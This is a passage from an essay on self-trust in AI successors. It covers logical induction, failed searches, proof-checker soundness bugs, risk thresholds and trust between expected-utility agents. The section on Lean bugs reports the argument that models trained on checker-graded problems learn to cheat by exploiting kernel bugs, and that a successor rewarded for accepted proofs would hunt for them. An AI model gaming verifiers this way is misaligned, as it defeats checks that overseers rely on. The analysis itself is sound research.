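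Both failures require someone to find the refutation or the contradiction first, so a length limit would help here too. The mechanism could reject any proof of more than n symbols, with its lemmas written out. Fallenstein and Kumar's argument would still work, since every accepted update would still have a proof, and the system would lose only those updates whose safety takes more than n symbols to prove. If the shortest refutation of the cardinals is much longer than n, no harmful version can use it to be accepted. A parent could use this limit to guard against the case that Tennant raised, in which a large-cardinal axiom contradicts set theory only through an infeasibly long proof. The parent would still have to choose n without knowing how long that proof is.

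## Relying on the bound without a proof

A parent in this position has only evidence about c(T), such as the fact that mathematicians have looked for contradictions in T and found none, and the record of whether similar theories have held up. The parent can use this evidence to try to estimate how likely Con_T(n) is, and then decide whether that is likely enough.

Ordinary probability theory is of little help, because a reasoner that obeyed it perfectly could never be unsure whether T has a contradiction of a given length. The theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. The axioms of arithmetic imply Con_T(n) if it is true and its negation if it is false, so anyone certain of the axioms must give Con_T(n) probability 1 or 0 from the start.

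### What a good inductive reasoner would come to believe

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, developed a theory of this kind of uncertainty. Their reasoner, a logical inductor, sets a price on sentences every day. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 percent. Meanwhile a slow process lists the theorems of some base theory S, such as PA. The prices must satisfy one condition: no trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time may earn unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that sets such prices. They also prove the following, assuming that S is consistent:

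- Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The price of Con_S(f(n)) on day n approaches one dollar as n grows.
- The same holds for Con_T(f(n)), where T is any other consistent theory whose axioms an algorithm can list. An inductor that sees only theorems of PA comes to trust ZFC for proofs of any given length.
- Suppose an efficient program lists theories T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on, all of them inconsistent. The price of "T_n is inconsistent" on day n approaches one dollar, however long the contradictions are.

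Garrabrant and colleagues call the results about consistent theories unimpressive by themselves. A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until someone produced a contradiction would satisfy them too. But that reasoner would keep trusting each T_n until a contradiction turned up in it, whereas a logical inductor learns to stop trusting it sooner.

A trading strategy shows why. Suppose the price of "T_n is inconsistent" were below 90 cents on infinitely many days n. A trader could buy one of these shares, wait until the list of theorems confirms the contradiction and the share pays a dollar, and then buy another. Each purchase earns at least ten cents, and the trader never risks more than 90 cents of its own money. Its profits would grow without limit, which the condition on prices rules out. The price must therefore eventually stay above 90 cents, and the same argument works for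 any threshold below a dollar.

The artificial theories S + not-d(10^k), for k = 1, 2, 3, …, form a list of this kind. All are inconsistent, and their shortest contradictions grow roughly as fast as 10^k. An inductor can see contradictions found in the first few and eventually learn to reject later ones immediately, even though their contradictions are too long for any computer to write out. Good inductive reasoning can thus expose an inconsistency long before anyone finds a contradiction, at least if the theory belongs to a recognisable family whose simpler members are already known to be inconsistent.

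The inductor also learns that these contradictions are far away. For large k, S + not-d(10^k) has no contradiction of at most 10^(k/2) symbols, and S can prove each statement of this form by checking strings. The same trading strategy therefore pushes the prices of these statements towards one dollar as well. The inductor ends up nearly certain that the theory is inconsistent and that it has no short contradiction. A parent would need both beliefs to rely knowingly on an inconsistent theory.

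If S is consistent and, unlike PA + "PA is inconsistent", does not prove its own inconsistency, then S can neither prove nor refute "S is consistent", so the inductor's price for that sentence settles strictly between zero and one dollar. Only the finite consistency statements get prices close to one dollar.

None of this settles what the parent should believe about a particular T by a given date. The trader may have to wait 10^100 days for its first dollar, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they have only poor bounds on how soon their guarantees take effect. They also prove that a logical inductor is still one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. Someone could set every price to zero for the first 10^100 days, and the prices would still meet the definition. If the list of theories repeats T forever, the theorem guarantees only that the inductor will eventually reject an inconsistent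 T, possibly after seeing the contradiction.

### What failed searches show

In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Chow imagines Stefan, a strict formalist for whom mathematical symbols have no meaning. Stefan can check the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, but he can't conclude from it that a computer searching for positive whole numbers with a² = 2b² will never find any. He can only observe that such searches have always failed and treat the claim that they always will as a well-confirmed theory, much as physicists treat the claim that no signal travels faster than light. A parent with no proof of Con_T(n) is in the same position.

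The value of a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose the parent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that T has a contradiction within the successor's reach. If a search that would have found such a contradiction half the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. If the search would have found it only one time in a hundred, the chance falls only to 0.99 percent.

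Nelson spent about 25 years trying to prove that PA is inconsistent. He looked for a general argument by which PA would prove both that a certain weak theory is consistent and that it isn't. Such an argument can expose a contradiction that is far too long to find by trial and error. His failure is therefore some evidence against long contradictions as well as short ones, though only against those his methods could have revealed. After withdrawing his claim that PA is inconsistent, he still called its consistency "an open problem".

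Voevodsky doubted the usual explanation for why searches fail, which is that the axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers. He pointed out that no algorithm can decide every property of numbers that PA can express, so if someone proved both P and not-P, we might be unable to calculate which one holds. He asked how confident we can then be that the numbers must either have the property or lack it. Most mathematicians find this much less troubling than he did, but a parent that shares his doubt has to rely more on the failed searches.

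The search for a contradiction in PA includes more than work on PA itself. According to Chow, Friedman showed that a contradiction in PA would produce one in a weak base theory combined with a standard theorem of analysis, which says that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has a subsequence whose terms get closer and closer together. Anyone who has used that theorem without reaching a contradiction has therefore also tested PA a little.

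Even so, a track record at one length is weak evidence about much greater lengths. Suppose that all the mathematics written so far would come to 10^15 symbols of formal proof and contains no contradiction, and that the successor will write 10^30. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (k + 1)/(k + m + 1) that the next m trials will all succeed after k successes and no failures. If every power of ten counts as one trial, there have been 15 successes and 15 trials remain, so the bound holds with a probability of about 52 percent. If every symbol counts as a trial, the probability is about one in 10^15. We can't tell from the record which way of counting is right, so the parent needs some understanding of T as well as a history of using it.

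### Systems that failed while people were using them

In 1893 Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a system meant to derive arithmetic from pure logic. One of his axioms implied that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. The contradiction takes only a few lines to derive, but the system had been in print for nine years before Frege learned of it.

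Frege was a very careful logician, and his axiom seemed obvious to him. No one found a contradiction for a few years, but that proved nothing because hardly anyone was looking. His case is no guide to how often natural theories have *distant* contradictions, since those would mostly go unnoticed.

More recent examples come from proof checkers, programs like Milawa and HOL4. A proof checker's kernel accepts or rejects proofs. If a successor uses a proof checker, the successor's theory is in practice whatever the kernel accepts, including anything it accepts because of a bug.

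*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that on 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False, Lean's equivalent of 0=1. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

The kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that a proof could exploit this bug even with comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Nanoda, a separate checker, did not have this bug, but Kumar found that a proof could exploit a different bug in nanoda as well and so pass both checkers.

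The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that six days earlier, the developers had fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less serious because exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including these two, and two of the five affected people who used comparator. The Lean Language Reference also describes a bug that allowed a false proof which nanoda accepted too, so a second, independently written program does not always catch the first one's mistakes.

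Rocq, a checker formerly called Coq, has had similar problems. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) describes a bug that entered with Coq 8.20 and lasted until Rocq 9.2.0. Rocq requires every recursive definition to terminate, but the bug let through one that never does. A user could then define a number equal to its own successor and use it to prove anything. Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions showed none.

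Another bug involved Rocq's universes, the levels into which it sorts types to block paradoxes like Russell's. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* explains that Rocq could stop enforcing the order of two levels, which allowed a paradox related to Russell's. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows a fix in the Rocq 9.3.0 packages that October. Coq's developers have long kept a public list of critical bugs, going back to version 8.0. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

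These were mistakes in programs, and they give no reason to think the axioms behind Lean or Rocq are inconsistent. They also cast little doubt on theorems that people have checked in good faith, since a proof has to be built in a peculiar way to exploit such a bug. But a parent can run a theory only by running a program. Even if c(T) is infinite, the kernel may accept a proof of 0=1 that fits on a page, and the probability of failure has to include that possibility.

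The Lean cases also show that whether a bug is found depends heavily on who is searching. Mathematicians wrote an enormous number of ordinary proofs in Lean without finding these bugs, and then a few people who went looking for them, some with the help of AI, found several within weeks. A bettor named Max, in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, expects more such discoveries. Companies have strong reasons to train AI models on problems that a proof checker can grade, and Max argues that this training keeps producing models that cheat. A successor that gains from any accepted proof would search in the same way, so years of honest use should give the parent little reassurance.

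### How small the risk has to be

Let b be what the parent gains by relying on T if the bound holds, L what it loses if the bound fails, and p the probability of failure. Relying on T is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)b > pL,

which is the same as p < b/(b + L). The gain b should be measured against the best alternative. If the successor could do nearly as well with PA as with PA plus some doubtful axiom, then b is only the small difference between them.

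If b = 1 and L = 10,000, p must be below 1/10,001, or about 0.01 percent, for the parent to expect a gain from a single decision. At p = 1/100,000 the parent can expect to gain about 0.9. At p = 1/1,000 it can expect to lose about 9, even though the bound holds 999 times out of 1,000.

Over 1,000 decisions in the same theory, the result depends on what happens after the first failure. (Here p is the chance that the bound fails at any point during the 1,000 decisions, and for simplicity the table leaves out gains made before a failure.)

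| Case | Gain if the bound holds | Loss if it fails | p must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 decisions, with one loss at most | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 decisions, all of them lost | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.01% |

Over 1,000 decisions, p is larger than it was for one. If each decision has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a contradiction, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 percent, just above the limit of 9.1 percent. That limit also applies only if someone notices the first failure and stops the successor. An unnoticed failure is closer to the last row.

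A limit of 0.01 percent is very hard to meet. Suppose the parent starts at p = 1 percent and runs a search that would find any reachable contradiction 99 times out of 100. If the search finds nothing, p falls to 0.0101 percent, still just above the limit. To put the risk at 1 in 10,000 from past successes instead, the parent would need, by Laplace's rule, to have seen about 10,000 comparable theories hold up without a failure. Nobody has a record like that for foundational theories, and the record for proof checkers is much worse. Confidence this high has to come from a good argument for why T is consistent, and p then has to include the chance that the argument contains a mistake.

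Mathematicians can get by with far less because their L is small. With b = 1 and L = 10, even a 9 percent risk passes the test. Chow expects that if someone found a contradiction in PA, mathematicians would study it, adopt slightly different axioms and carry on. A parent whose successor takes irreversible actions can't repair its mistakes this way.

### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

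A parent that weighs gains and losses like this differs from the agent in the original model, which acted only on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the paper's definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. The paper follows up on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that trust might be easier to establish for such agents.

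Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they act as they would have wanted to commit to acting beforehand, given their original beliefs. If such an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation, and is rewarded only for what it does and not for how it thinks, it gains nothing by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has worked out all its later actions in advance, which goes against the Vingean principle.

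Their main theorem is about an agent that decides one situation at a time. It does not know what it will do later, only that it will take the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose it could now force one particular response in some later situation. The theorem says that it never strictly prefers to do so, for these reasons:

1. Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as leaving the later agent alone and learning that it would have chosen that response anyway. This is the assumption that the world is fair.
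2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and some specific later response.
3. The agent expects "whatever response comes out best in my calculation" to be worth at least as much as any specific response it could name now.
4. It is certain that the later agent will choose by this calculation. It is also certain that the response which looks best on its own is the one that fits best with its present action. So it already expects to do this well without forcing anything.

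The argument depends mostly on line 3. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know which move it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent must also be able to reason about its own expectations, and each modification may change only one response.

The theorem also assumes that the earlier and the later agent share the same original beliefs and goals, so it does not cover a successor that reasons from axioms its parent doubts. With the numbers from the decision test, line 3 can be false. If the risk of failure is 1 in 1,000 and the parent can force a harmless fallback worth 0, leaving the choice to the successor is worth about −9, so the parent prefers the fallback. The theorem shows that a parent has no reason to interfere if it already trusts the successor's calculations, but it does not establish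 whether they deserve that trust.

Demski and colleagues want to replace this assumption with a realistic account, starting from logical induction, of agents that are unsure what their own calculations will produce. One obstacle is that a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so it makes little sense for an agent to do what would have been best according to them. They conjecture that some extra conditions on those beliefs would be enough, but have not yet proved this.

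### Trust as a default

People do arithmetic without first estimating p, and some philosophers think they don't need to estimate it. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, examines the thesis that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to accepting that it is sound. In Leon Horsten's 2021 version, working in S presupposes that S is sound. Someone who works in S can therefore be entitled to believe Con(S) without a proof of it.

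This describes how people behave, and it avoids an endless demand for further proofs. As Chow says, any proof of consistency assumes something, and at some point one has to take something for granted. If the parent is entitled to believe Con(T), it is entitled to believe Con_T(n) for every n, so it doesn't need to consider a bound.

Halbach objects that soundness can't be taken for granted. Logicians have made bad mistakes even in writing down systems of logic, and he would not accept a claim of entitlement in place of a soundness proof in an exam. The thesis also can't hold for every theory someone might accept. For instance, PA + "PA is inconsistent" contradicts the statement of its own consistency. So does S + not-d(10^100), and in that case the contradiction is short enough for an agent to reach.

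One could reply that the entitlement covers only reasonable theories and that these are unreasonable, so Halbach looks for a reasonable theory that goes wrong. He starts with PA and adds a predicate "is true" that works as expected with "not", "and" and "every". The result proves nothing false about numbers. He then adds the principle that everything this theory proves is true, then the same principle for the enlarged theory, and so on. None of these finite stages proves anything false about numbers, and neither does the theory that combines them all. But adding the principle for the combined theory produces a contradiction. Halbach calls this the overthinking objection, since a person who accepts a harmless theory seems to be committed, step by step, to everything. He grants that it isn't decisive, because one could still deny that the starting theory was reasonable, and he would like to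 see more examples.

The parent has a more practical difficulty, because an entitlement gives permission to believe something, but the decision test needs a probability. Frege was presumably as entitled to trust his axioms in 1893 as anyone is to trust a theory that has caused no trouble so far. Such default trust is sensible when a mistake would do little harm, but the parent can't use it to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 100,000, and with L = 10,000 the decision depends on which it is.

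Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". He thinks people imagine a structure in which the axioms hold, or adopt a theory of truth for them, and piece together an informal proof of soundness. Then they forget that they used anything beyond the axioms. For PA, these extra assumptions are hard to doubt. For more precarious theories, it isn't clear what the assumptions would be, and people become less confident that the theory is sound. A parent that trusts T by default should try to recover the informal argument behind that trust, because its estimate of p can only be as good as that argument.
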